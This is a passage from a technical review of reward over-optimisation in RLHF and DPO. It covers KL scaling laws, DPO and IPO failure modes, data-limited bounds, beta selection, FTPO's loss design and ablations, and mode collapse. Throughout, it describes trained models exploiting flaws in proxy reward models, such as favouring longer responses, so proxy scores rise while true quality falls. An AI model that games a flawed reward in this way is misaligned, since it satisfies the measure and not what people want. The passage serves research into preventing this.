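The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain is 0.8 at a KL of 1 and 1.2 at a KL of 4. It peaks at 1.25 when the KL is 6.25, then falls to 0.8 at 16 and zero at 25.

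Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000, a shift of about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails for very small shifts, because its slope at zero is infinite.

The two constants roughly correspond to different errors in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise that happens to be positive. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, only half of any gain in proxy score is real. This lowers a, but it can't make quality fall, because the gold score still rises with the proxy score.

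Preference falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the optimised model shifts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data where longer responses were always better. It keeps rewarding length even when the optimised model's responses are longer than any in that data and extra length no longer helps. They think errors like this account for most of b.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted preferences barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data didn't improve the gold score, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. An optimised model with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

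Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of against KL, the two methods looked much more alike. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimised.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty from the RLHF objective. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on the KL a run had reached, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. They caution that this result may be very sensitive to hyperparameters.

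### DPO and related methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses. With u standing for β times the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, the losses are

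DPO: −log σ(u)

IPO: (u − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − u)

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the ones in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL increased. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL kept growing.

IPO ended with a lower KL than DPO at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. IPO's loss rises again when u exceeds 1, so training then reduces the gap. SLiC's loss stays flat beyond that point, and SLiC behaved much like DPO. Under the same settings, the smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones, and its performance began to decline almost at once.

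When win rates replaced gold scores, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, did about as well, and the best-of-n formula has that form. The results support using d as the scale, but they don't show which formula is right.

Training statistics were a poor guide to where the win rate peaked. For DPO and SLiC, neither loss nor preference accuracy was closely related to the win rate. A fall in the chosen summaries' probabilities wasn't a reliable warning either, since win rates rose as those probabilities began to fall and dropped only after they had fallen further.

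Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the preference pairs, which determine little about the trained model's probabilities. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, the first two equally likely under the reference model. If one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model also makes those two equally likely. The loss is the same whether the model gives them 50% each or gives them 0.1% each and the unrated third response 99.8%. In a small experiment with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

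### The limit set by preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model of selection.

In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, so p describes how far comparisons made for one prompt are useful for another. The dataset holds M comparisons between pairs, which someone picked without knowing the rewards or the future prompts. The reference model knows nothing about the rewards. The trained model may use the comparisons in any way, provided that its average KL from the reference model is at most K. Its expected gain in gold reward is then at most

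σ·√( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL and once by the data. For the KL, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality, which says that the average of any function under one distribution is at most the KL from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average exponential of the function under the second. Apply it to t times the reward's excess over its mean, for any positive t. Since the rewards are normally distributed, dividing by t gives

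gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

In the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM are admissible on average. The dataset has no information about the other responses, so choosing one of them has an expected gain of zero. The trained model therefore can't do better, on average, than picking the best admissible response that appears in the comparisons. The expected maximum of m normal variables grows no faster than σ·√(2·log m), and using the same t as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, completes the proof. Noisy labels don't change the bound, because they contain no more information than accurate ones.

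The table gives the maximum gain in units of σ for an illustrative p of 0.001. The data limit, log(1 + 2pM), is 1.9 nats for 3,000 comparisons, 6.4 for 300,000 and 8.7 for 3 million.

| KL budget K | M = 3,000 | M = 300,000 | M = 3,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 6.4 | 1.97 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 3.58 | 4.17 |

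Quadrupling the KL divergence doubles the maximum preference gain until the amount of data limits it. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence beyond 6.4 nats adds nothing to the maximum gain. Ten times as much data would raise that maximum by only 17%.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that some datasets and proxies come close to the bound. The dataset contains comparisons of every pair among about √(2M) responses, and the trained model picks the highest-ranked of roughly e^K admissible responses. For large M and fixed p, this comes within a factor of √2 of the maximum. The guarantee holds only if p·√(2M) is at least 4, which at p = 0.001 requires 8 million comparisons. With the 300,000 in the table, 6.4 nats is an upper bound that may not be attainable.

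The bound levels off as the KL budget grows but never falls, because a model that used its comparisons perfectly would leave any excess budget unused. Real curves fall because proxies give overconfident scores to unfamiliar responses.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They took 1,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot-comparison site and sampled 600 responses to each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They then repeated the test with the same responses reweighted in proportion to exp(r/β), which approximates π_opt.

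The model predicts that the peak grows with √(log M). For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with accurate labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. In another set of runs, where random noise reversed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% or more of the variation.

A plain log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The fits are close because √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M over the tested range. Halfway along that range, the two shapes differ by only about 4% of the total rise. For the larger proxies with accurate labels, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. Overall, the data are much stronger evidence against rapid growth than for the square root specifically.

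The rewards also weren't quite normally distributed: for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side, which suggests that outstanding responses may be rarer than a normal distribution implies. Both optimisation methods choose among samples from the reference model without updating any weights. Preference fine-tuning changes shared weights, which has side effects that add to the KL, so it may gain less for the same KL.

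### Probability against quality

If a preference-tuned model gives up probability under the reference model to gain reward, the exchange should be visible in the text it writes. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, derive it from the formula for π_opt. Taking logarithms gives

log π_opt = log π_ref + r/β − log Z

Over a large sample of the tuned model's texts, the average of log π_opt is close to a constant, the negative of the model's entropy. The average log-probability under the reference model plus the average reward divided by β must therefore be nearly constant too, so samples with a higher average reward have a lower average log-probability under the reference model. At β = 0.1, each extra unit of average reward comes with a drop of about 10 in that average log-probability.

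Tan and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF. They sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts with 25 combinations of temperature and truncation method, then drew many large sets of texts from these answers. Across these sets, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93. The correlation was −0.97 for a DPO-trained Mistral model, with reward measured by the model's own implicit reward.

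Individual texts showed the opposite relationship, with a positive rank correlation of 0.38 between probability and reward for the Llama model. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship among individual cases reverses when groups are compared. A text's low probability therefore doesn't make it likely to be good.

Changing the sampler moves a model along this trade-off without retraining. In the experiments, higher temperatures lowered the average log-probability and raised the average reward. At temperature 1, truncated sampling produced more probable text than plain sampling, but with a lower reward. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing the sampler to raise the reward, or to lower it when the reward model may have been over-optimised.

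Raising the temperature doesn't always raise the reward. The derivation applies to plain samples from one fixed model, and changing the temperature changes the distribution and its entropy. In the three-response example at β = 1, halving the temperature over whole responses raises the average reward from 1.06 to 1.12. In the reported results, top-p at 0.90 also gave a higher average reward than top-p at 0.95, although it truncates more. Length may explain part of the correlation, since longer texts have lower total log-probabilities and reward models often score them higher. A reward model may also fail to penalise faults that a reader would notice, such as the stray characters that high temperatures can introduce, so readers should check samples before a team adopts a setting based on its reward.

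### What the curves cannot settle

All of these curves use a model's scores in place of human judgments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may share errors, in which case a gold model would miss some of the faults that a proxy encourages. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a gold reward model that agrees with recorded preferences on 75.2% of validation pairs. People will disagree about some of the remaining pairs, but others may be the gold model's mistakes. A curve measured with a gold model could peak later than one based on human judgments, or not fall at all.

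Two models can also have the same KL after very different changes. In the three-response example, a model that gives the responses probabilities of 93.5%, 5% and 1.5% has the same KL as the optimal model at β = 1, but its average reward falls from 0.50 to 0.08, while the optimal model's rises.

Experiments show the same problem less starkly. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two reinforcement-learning algorithms by varying the KL penalty and plotting reward against KL. The curves nearly coincide, so KL can be a fair basis for comparing closely related methods. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines a method that rewards entropy instead of closeness to the reference model. It finds that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model over-optimised severely even though its KL values were similar to those of the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, so a KL budget that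 is safe for one model may not be safe for another in the same family.

### Choosing β and a KL budget

DPO users control the KL only indirectly, through β, and small changes in β can matter a great deal. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback at five values of β. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, and corrected the scores for length.

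| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text |

The best values of β were five to ten times lower than the usual 0.1. For Tulu, though, halving the best β lowered the score below its starting point, and halving it again made the model write degenerate text. The share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the better response a higher probability kept rising as β fell, and reached 68% for that last Tulu model. As in the Reddit experiments, the damage didn't show up in how well the model ranked pairs.

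Liu and colleagues found a possible cause in individual tokens. At lower β, the probabilities of a small group of tokens changed drastically, with some becoming about 22,000 times less likely on average. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response had the largest drop in probability, and responses grew longer. A constraint on whole responses doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

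The best β also depends on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with a stronger reference model built on the same base, the best β rose from 0.01 to 1.0 and the score from 16.25 to 20.25. The same reference model made Tulu worse than it had been before DPO. A published β is therefore only a starting point, even for a model of the same size.

Aouad and colleagues' formula can't give an exact KL budget either, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 4.1 nats if p is 0.0001 and 8.7 if p is 0.01. The formula is more useful for estimating how much to raise the budget as the dataset grows. If pM is already large, ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats of KL.

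A KL limit also can't repair a bad reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that under a tighter limit, training still maximises the same flawed reward, only over fewer possible models. It cites large reinforcement-learning runs on reasoning tasks that succeeded without any KL penalty, including one whose rewards came from fixed rules. Those successes give little reason to drop the limit when the reward is a learned model of human taste.

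A team has to measure its own curve. It can train at several values of β, save checkpoints from the first quarter of the data onwards, and plot quality against the square root of KL on held-out prompts. The judge should be a different model from the one that supplied the training preferences, and people should check a sample of its verdicts near the curve's peak. If several checkpoints score about the same, the one with the lowest KL is the safest choice, because the extra shift in the others has produced no measurable gain.

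## Training methods that limit the shift

A team can keep a preference-tuned model close to its reference model by raising β, lowering the learning rate, stopping early or averaging the trained weights with earlier ones. These controls act on the whole model, whereas Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) limits how far individual logits move at the positions it trains on.

### Learning rate and β

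*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, at many combinations of learning rate and β. It rated the resulting models in Elo points, where the gap between two models converts to the chance that one wins a comparison of their answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination was about 295 points above the worst, enough to win 84.5% of comparisons against it. DPO's gain over the supervised checkpoint was only 176 points, so the worst combination left the model well below that checkpoint.

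The best learning rate depended on the test. With β at 0.01, the 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat benchmarks at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and best on fixed tests at 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times as high. A team that tunes only on fixed tests could pick a learning rate that is too high for a chat model. The best settings also didn't carry over reliably between model sizes or datasets. Tuning on a very small model to save money looks especially risky, because two judge models ranked the settings similarly for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but differently at 0.6 billion.

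Raising β tightens the constraint in the DPO objective, but it also makes early updates larger, because the gradient weight on each pair starts at β/2. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) measured the combined effect by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The shift was largest at an intermediate β. The model barely changed at β = 0.0005, but reached a KL of 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and only 0.54 at β = 0.01.

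Suppose that training effectively stops on a pair once the push falls below some small tolerance τ. Setting β·σ(−βg) equal to τ gives the gap at which this happens:

g = log(β/τ − 1) / β

If β is below 2τ, the push is too weak from the start. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that. Kruzhilov estimates τ at about 0.0006 for these runs, so the gap should peak near β = 0.0028. The formula then predicts a gap about a third smaller at β = 0.01 than at 0.002, and the measured KL was also about a third smaller. The estimate of τ comes from the same runs, so the match is a consistency check and not an independent test.

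In these runs, the usual values of β, from 0.01 to 1, lie above the peak, where a higher β does limit the shift. With AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales gradients, most of the effect doesn't appear until β is very small. But τ depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, so the peak can move. The loss doesn't measure how far a model has shifted, because it depends only on the product of β and the gap. Kruzhilov found runs whose loss curves were nearly identical but whose KL differed several-fold.

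*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a higher β is safer. It reports sharp changes in Mistral-7B's capabilities within a narrow band of β. In some tests, training at a higher β did damage that remained after β was lowered. One possible cause is larger updates at an unchanged learning rate. A team that raises β should measure the KL afterwards instead of assuming that it fell.

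### When to stop

Early stopping needs a signal for when to stop, and the signals that take the least compute are unreliable. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports DPO runs in which higher evaluation loss coincided with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse checkpoint. Mahadik and colleagues found that validation loss was also a poor guide for choosing among settings. On a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, the setting with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.53 across all benchmarks. For the smallest model, that setting was the worst on chat tests.

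*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* concludes that early stopping isn't an option because nobody can monitor win rate during training. That seems too strong, since a judge can compare samples from saved checkpoints, though this takes time and money. It may not be necessary to train every setting to the end, because Mahadik and colleagues found that scores after 20–30% of training helped to rank the settings.

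The probability of the chosen responses takes less work to measure and is useful on some tasks. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 DPO configurations on an agent that handles customer requests by calling software tools. In one overfitted run, the score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. Checking whether the chosen responses had become more likely than under the reference model was a better way to pick a checkpoint than using reward margin or preference accuracy.

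In the Reddit summarisation experiments, by contrast, win rates kept rising as the chosen summaries began to lose probability. The results may differ because a post has many good summaries, whereas an agent usually has few correct actions.

### Averaging weights and moving the reference

A team can also undo part of an update after training. Write θ_ref for the reference model's weights and θ for the trained model's. Averaging them gives

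θ_avg = θ_ref + a·(θ − θ_ref)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the update to keep. If the update is small, each logit changes by about a times as much as before. At a single position, applying that factor to the optimum π_ref·exp(r/β) turns r/β into a·r/β, so keeping half the update resembles doubling β without retraining. It leaves about half the reward gain and a quarter of the KL. After a large update the network no longer responds linearly to its weights, and only a test can show what the averaged model does.

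*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) adapted models to Wolof, a West African language, with supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO on about 234,000 preference pairs, nearly all in English and none in Wolof. The best mixture was an equal average of the original, supervised and DPO models' weights, which keeps two thirds of the supervised update and one third of the DPO update. The aim was to learn a new language without forgetting, so these proportions may not suit an ordinary chat model.

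Averaging checkpoints from one preference run is a milder step, because they have all already moved away from the reference model. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) did this with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that uses no reference model. The best merge scored about 1% higher than the final checkpoint on tests of toxicity and truthfulness. That merge was the best of several on those same tests, so chance may account for some of the gain.

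The evidence from reward models, which score text instead of writing it, is less encouraging. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), keeping three quarters of an update helped a Llama reward model somewhat, but keeping a smaller share hurt it on both familiar and new data. Early stopping and a smaller trainable add-on to the weights also did worse than the paper's own method.

Other methods move the reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes sDPO, which trains in stages and uses the model from each stage as the reference for the next, and TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. The formula for π_opt shows how this can loosen the limit. If two stages at the same β teach the same reward, the result is

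π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β)

up to normalisation, which is what a single stage at half the β would produce. In the example with three possible responses, two stages at β = 1 would raise the KL from the original model to 1.06, compared with 0.30 after the first stage alone. A team using these methods should therefore keep measuring KL from the original model.

### How FTPO collects its pairs

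Paech and colleagues designed FTPO to stop a model overusing certain words and phrases. The method trains on a single token at a time, so it needs the exact position where each unwanted phrase begins.

1. The model writes 2,000 stories from Reddit prompts. A program compares them with human text and puts the most overused expressions on a ban list. One list of 2,000 items held 1,000 words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases.
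2. The model writes again from the same prompts, using a sampler that watches for banned expressions. When one appears, the sampler goes back to its first token.
3. The program stores the text up to that point, with the token that began the banned expression as the rejected token. The chosen tokens are alternatives at the same position that pass a min-p filter and don't begin another banned expression.
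4. The sampler continues from one of the alternatives. If none passes the filter, the program stores nothing.

The min-p setting was 0.01, so a chosen token had to be at least 1% as likely as the top token. The program also dropped samples with fewer than four chosen tokens and some samples with very common rejected tokens.

According to Paech's code documentation, *Auto-Antislop*, the rejected token is typically the most likely one by a large margin. This avoids the main condition for the squeezing effect, which is that the rejected token is unlikely. Using several chosen tokens keeps the freed probability from all going to a single replacement.

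Banning a phrase by its first token can also suppress that token where it is appropriate. If the model writes "her voice barely a whisper", the rejected token is "voice". Training makes "voice" less likely after that text, but because the model uses the same weights in every context, the word may also become less likely elsewhere.

### The three terms of the loss

Let y_j be token j's logit in the model being trained. For each chosen token c and the rejected token r, FTPO computes the gap Δ = y_c − y_r and compares it with a margin m:

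ℓ = log( 1 + e^(m − Δ) )

w = (m − Δ)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1

L_pref = Σ w·ℓ / Σ w

The sums run over the chosen tokens in the sample. At the default margin of 2, a chosen token is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected one. The weight w is 1 when a chosen token scores no higher than the rejected token, 0.5 when it scores 1 higher, and 0 when it scores at least 2 higher. If four chosen tokens all reach the margin, the rejected token's probability is at most 3.3%.

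The weights direct the push towards the chosen tokens that are furthest behind, but because they are divided by their sum, they don't make the push fade out for the sample as a whole. If only one chosen token is still short of the margin, its weight cancels, and the push on its gap is σ(m − Δ). This stays above one half until the gap reaches 2, when the push stops completely.

DPO measures its gap relative to the reference model, whereas FTPO uses the raw gap. A chosen token at 6% and a rejected one at 60% start with a gap of −2.3, so FTPO has to widen it by 4.3. A pair already at the margin gets no push from FTPO, while DPO gives both pairs the same initial push. IPO also has a target, but a relative one. In Kruzhilov's notation it aims for a gain of 1/(2β) over the reference model, or 5 at β = 0.1, however far behind the chosen token began. (The IPO formula given earlier defines β differently,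 with a target of 1/β.)

The other two terms are penalties on d_j = y_j − y_j,ref, the change in each logit since the start of training. T is the set of chosen and rejected tokens, and N is the rest of the vocabulary:

L_other = Σ_{j in N} d_j² / |N|

L_target = Σ_{j in T} max( |d_j| − 0.5, 0 )² / |T|

L = L_pref + 0.4·L_other + 0.05·L_target

The chosen and rejected logits have to move for the model to learn, so each can move by half a unit without penalty, and the smaller coefficient applies beyond that. The larger coefficient holds the other logits in place.

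### KL or squared error on logits

A KL penalty is the usual way to hold a model near its reference. With p_j for token j's probability in the reference model, the KL for a small change is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · [ Σ p_j·d_j² − ( Σ p_j·d_j )² ]

This is half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. Like the mean absolute logit change, L_other weights every token equally, however unlikely, and penalises adding a constant to every logit.

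The table compares two changes in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. In the first, the logit of a single token rises by 1. That token has a 20% probability and is outside the training pair. In the second, the logits of nearly all the tokens rise by 1, but these tokens have a combined probability of only 1%.

| Change | Total variation | KL(tuned ‖ reference) | Mean squared logit change |
|---|---|---|---|
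| One token at 20% gains 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.000007 |
| The unlikely tokens, 1% in total, each gain 1 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

The first change affects about twelve times as many draws as the second, and its KL is eleven times larger, but the second change's squared error is about 150,000 times larger. Paech's July 2026 report for Liquid AI, *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, calls the penalty "KL-like", but the penalty weights tokens very differently from KL.

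Paech chose squared error because a KL penalty includes the softmax, which "creates learning pressure on the whole vocab", while FTPO is meant to make small, targeted updates. The gradient of KL(tuned ‖ reference) allows a check on this. With q for the tuned model's probabilities, the derivative for token k's logit is

∂KL/∂z_k = q_k · ( log(q_k/p_k) − KL )

Suppose the rejected token starts at 60%, the chosen token at 10%, and a third token at 20%. Training lowers the rejected token's logit by 1.5 and raises the chosen token's by 1.5. The KL is then 0.66, and its derivative with respect to the third token's logit is −0.12, so a KL penalty would raise that logit even though training hasn't moved it. A squared-error penalty on the logits would not change it. If the third token had started at one in a million, the derivative would be only −0.0000006.

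As Paech correctly notes, a KL penalty acts on tokens outside the pair, but it affects almost entirely the likely ones. Squared error penalizes every logit that has moved, including the logits of tokens the model would almost never sample at that position. If the aim were only to preserve the text sampled there, KL would be the better measure.

The case for squared error is stronger when we consider other positions, because a token that is unlikely at one position can be likely at another. If training lowers the probability of "seven" after "The sky turned" by changing its unembedding vector, "seven" may also become less likely after "five, six". KL at the first position would barely increase, since "seven" was already unlikely there. All the logits at a position also depend on the same hidden embedding h, so their average squared change roughly measures how far h has moved. The weight changes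 that moved h probably also move the embeddings of other texts.

On this view, the squared error on unlikely tokens is a sign of damage elsewhere. A KL penalty computed on a broad sample of ordinary text could detect that damage more directly, but it would need extra computation. FTPO's published ablations vary the margin and the penalty on chosen and rejected tokens, but none uses a KL penalty, so neither Paech's reason nor this defence has been tested directly.

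### What the ablation shows about the margin

Paech and colleagues tested two parts of the loss by training gemma-3-12b on 10,000 samples, stopping at 95% preference accuracy. In one run they raised the margin from 2 to 16, which practically disables it. In two others they changed the coefficient of L_target from 0.05, to 0 in one and 0.4 in the other. GPT-5 graded the writing against a rubric, and the model scored 67.8 before this training. The middle columns show the average change in each group of logits, and the last column shows the change in the rejected logit minus the change in the other logits.

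| Run | Writing quality | Suppression of unwanted phrases | Chosen | Rejected | Other | Rejected minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 | −3.7 |
| No margin | 19.6 | 98.2% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 | −6.7 |
| No target penalty | 39.7 | 94.5% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 | −5.1 |
| Strong target penalty | 69.7 | 55.9% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 | −1.6 |

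Without the margin, the model ended up repeating single words. With the strong penalty it kept its quality but reached only 74% preference accuracy by the end of training. (The paper's text gives a 71% loss of quality for the run without the target penalty, but its table shows 42%. A loss of 71% matches the run without the margin.)

Only differences between logits affect probabilities, so the last column is more informative than the raw fall in the rejected logit. Writing quality gets worse as the numbers in the last column get larger. Ranking the runs by drift in the other logits doesn't match their ranking by quality. That drift was by far the largest in the run without the target penalty, but quality was lowest in the run without the margin, where the other logits had drifted little more than in the default run.

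Paech and colleagues don't offer this interpretation, and it rests on four runs. The runs with larger relative drops also suppressed more phrases, so their results don't separate the effect of a deep drop from the effect of suppressing more phrases. Large movements in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average for the other logits.

Pushing an already unlikely token further down probably harmed the writing because it kept changing shared weights, which altered the text at other positions. If the rejected token starts at 60% and nothing else moves, a relative drop of 3.7 logits takes it to 3.7%, and a drop of 6.7 takes it to 0.2%. The extra three logits change fewer than four draws in a hundred at that position, which alone can hardly explain why writing quality fell from 67.9 to 19.6.

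How a model widens the gap between chosen and rejected logits also seems to matter. The gap grew by almost the same amount in the default run (5.2) as in the run without the target penalty (5.4). But the chosen logits rose by 1.5 relative to the others in the default run, and by only 0.3 without the penalty. Nearly all of the increase in the run without the penalty came from pushing the rejected token down.

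### FTPO and DPO at the same preference accuracy

DPO damaged gemma-3-12b's writing once preference accuracy passed about 40%, while FTPO reached nearly 100% in the same experiment with little loss of writing quality. Paech and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that both methods reached each accuracy target after about the same number of samples.

At β = 0.1, DPO keeps training on preference pairs after the model has learned to favor the preferred option, so the gap within those pairs keeps widening while the model learns the remaining ones. FTPO stops training on a pair once the preferred option leads by a set margin.

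Raising β to 1.0 makes DPO stop sooner. On a ban list of 1,000 items, Paech and colleagues found that this kept DPO's quality loss below 1% but suppressed only 74.7% of the unwanted phrases, while FTPO suppressed 94.4% with a similarly small loss. The main comparisons used β = 0.1, so they overstate how much DPO must reduce quality. A fairer comparison is at similar quality, where FTPO suppresses about 20 percentage points more of the unwanted phrases.

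The min-p filter allows a chosen token to start out 100 times less likely than the rejected one, a log-probability gap of −4.6. This may explain why a high β left more phrases in place. With β = 1, DPO's push has dropped to 2% of its initial strength by the time the two tokens are equally likely, so the hardest pairs may never reverse. With β = 0.1 they can reverse, but the easy pairs are then pushed too far. FTPO avoids this conflict by stopping the push on each pair according to its raw gap.

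Both methods trained only the last five layers and the output layer, which limits the shift. For Llama-3.3-70B, Paech and colleagues had to train the output layer alone to avoid repetition in long stories. The hidden embeddings then stay fixed, and the preference term changes only the unembedding vectors of chosen and rejected tokens. Other tokens' logits don't move, but the logits of the trained tokens can still change in other contexts. Suppression was weaker as a result, at 66%.

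Other models may not tolerate FTPO training to high preference accuracy as well as gemma-3-12b does. Paech recommends stopping at 80–90% accuracy, or lower for models that degrade easily. Liquid AI stopped at 35% for the small reasoning models in its report because longer training tended to degrade them and often created new repetitive loops. Those runs may have been more prone to damage because they trained the attention and feed-forward weights as well as the output layer.

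## How the shift narrows the range of responses

A model's responses can lose most of their variety even when training keeps the model close to its reference. This can happen even when training reaches the optimum of its objective, because that optimum turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

### How the optimum concentrates probability

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and one earns a reward 0.5 higher than the other. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), and the normalising constant cancels when we compare the two:

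π_opt(y₁) / π_opt(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β )

At β = 0.1 the ratio is exp(5), or about 148 to 1. If these are the only possible responses, the better one gets 99.3% of the probability.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a modest reward gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the better response 62% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal model would also give that response 62% of the time, matching the split among raters. At β = 0.1, it would almost never give the response that 38% of raters prefer.

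In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty often loses variety by design. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The formula also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum.

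Rewarding all correct answers equally doesn't solve the problem. If a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, the exponentials cancel, so correct answers keep the ratio they had under the reference model at any β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time, by another 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. At a very low β, the failures vanish, and the fine-tuned model uses the first method about 94% of the time and the second about 6%.

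Human raters may add to the concentration. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer responses with high probability under a base model, even among equally correct ones. If the reward includes a familiarity bonus of c·log π_ref, the optimal distribution is proportional to π_ref^(1 + c/β). With c = 0.05 and β = 0.1, a ratio of 10 to 1 in the reference model becomes 32 to 1.

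### Reversing the KL penalty

Since KL(tuned ‖ reference) has a reputation for being mode-seeking, penalising KL(reference ‖ tuned) instead looks like an easy fix. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the swapped penalty:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to the two responses above.

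| β | Ratio with a penalty on KL(tuned ‖ reference) | Ratio with a penalty on KL(reference ‖ tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 100 to 1 |

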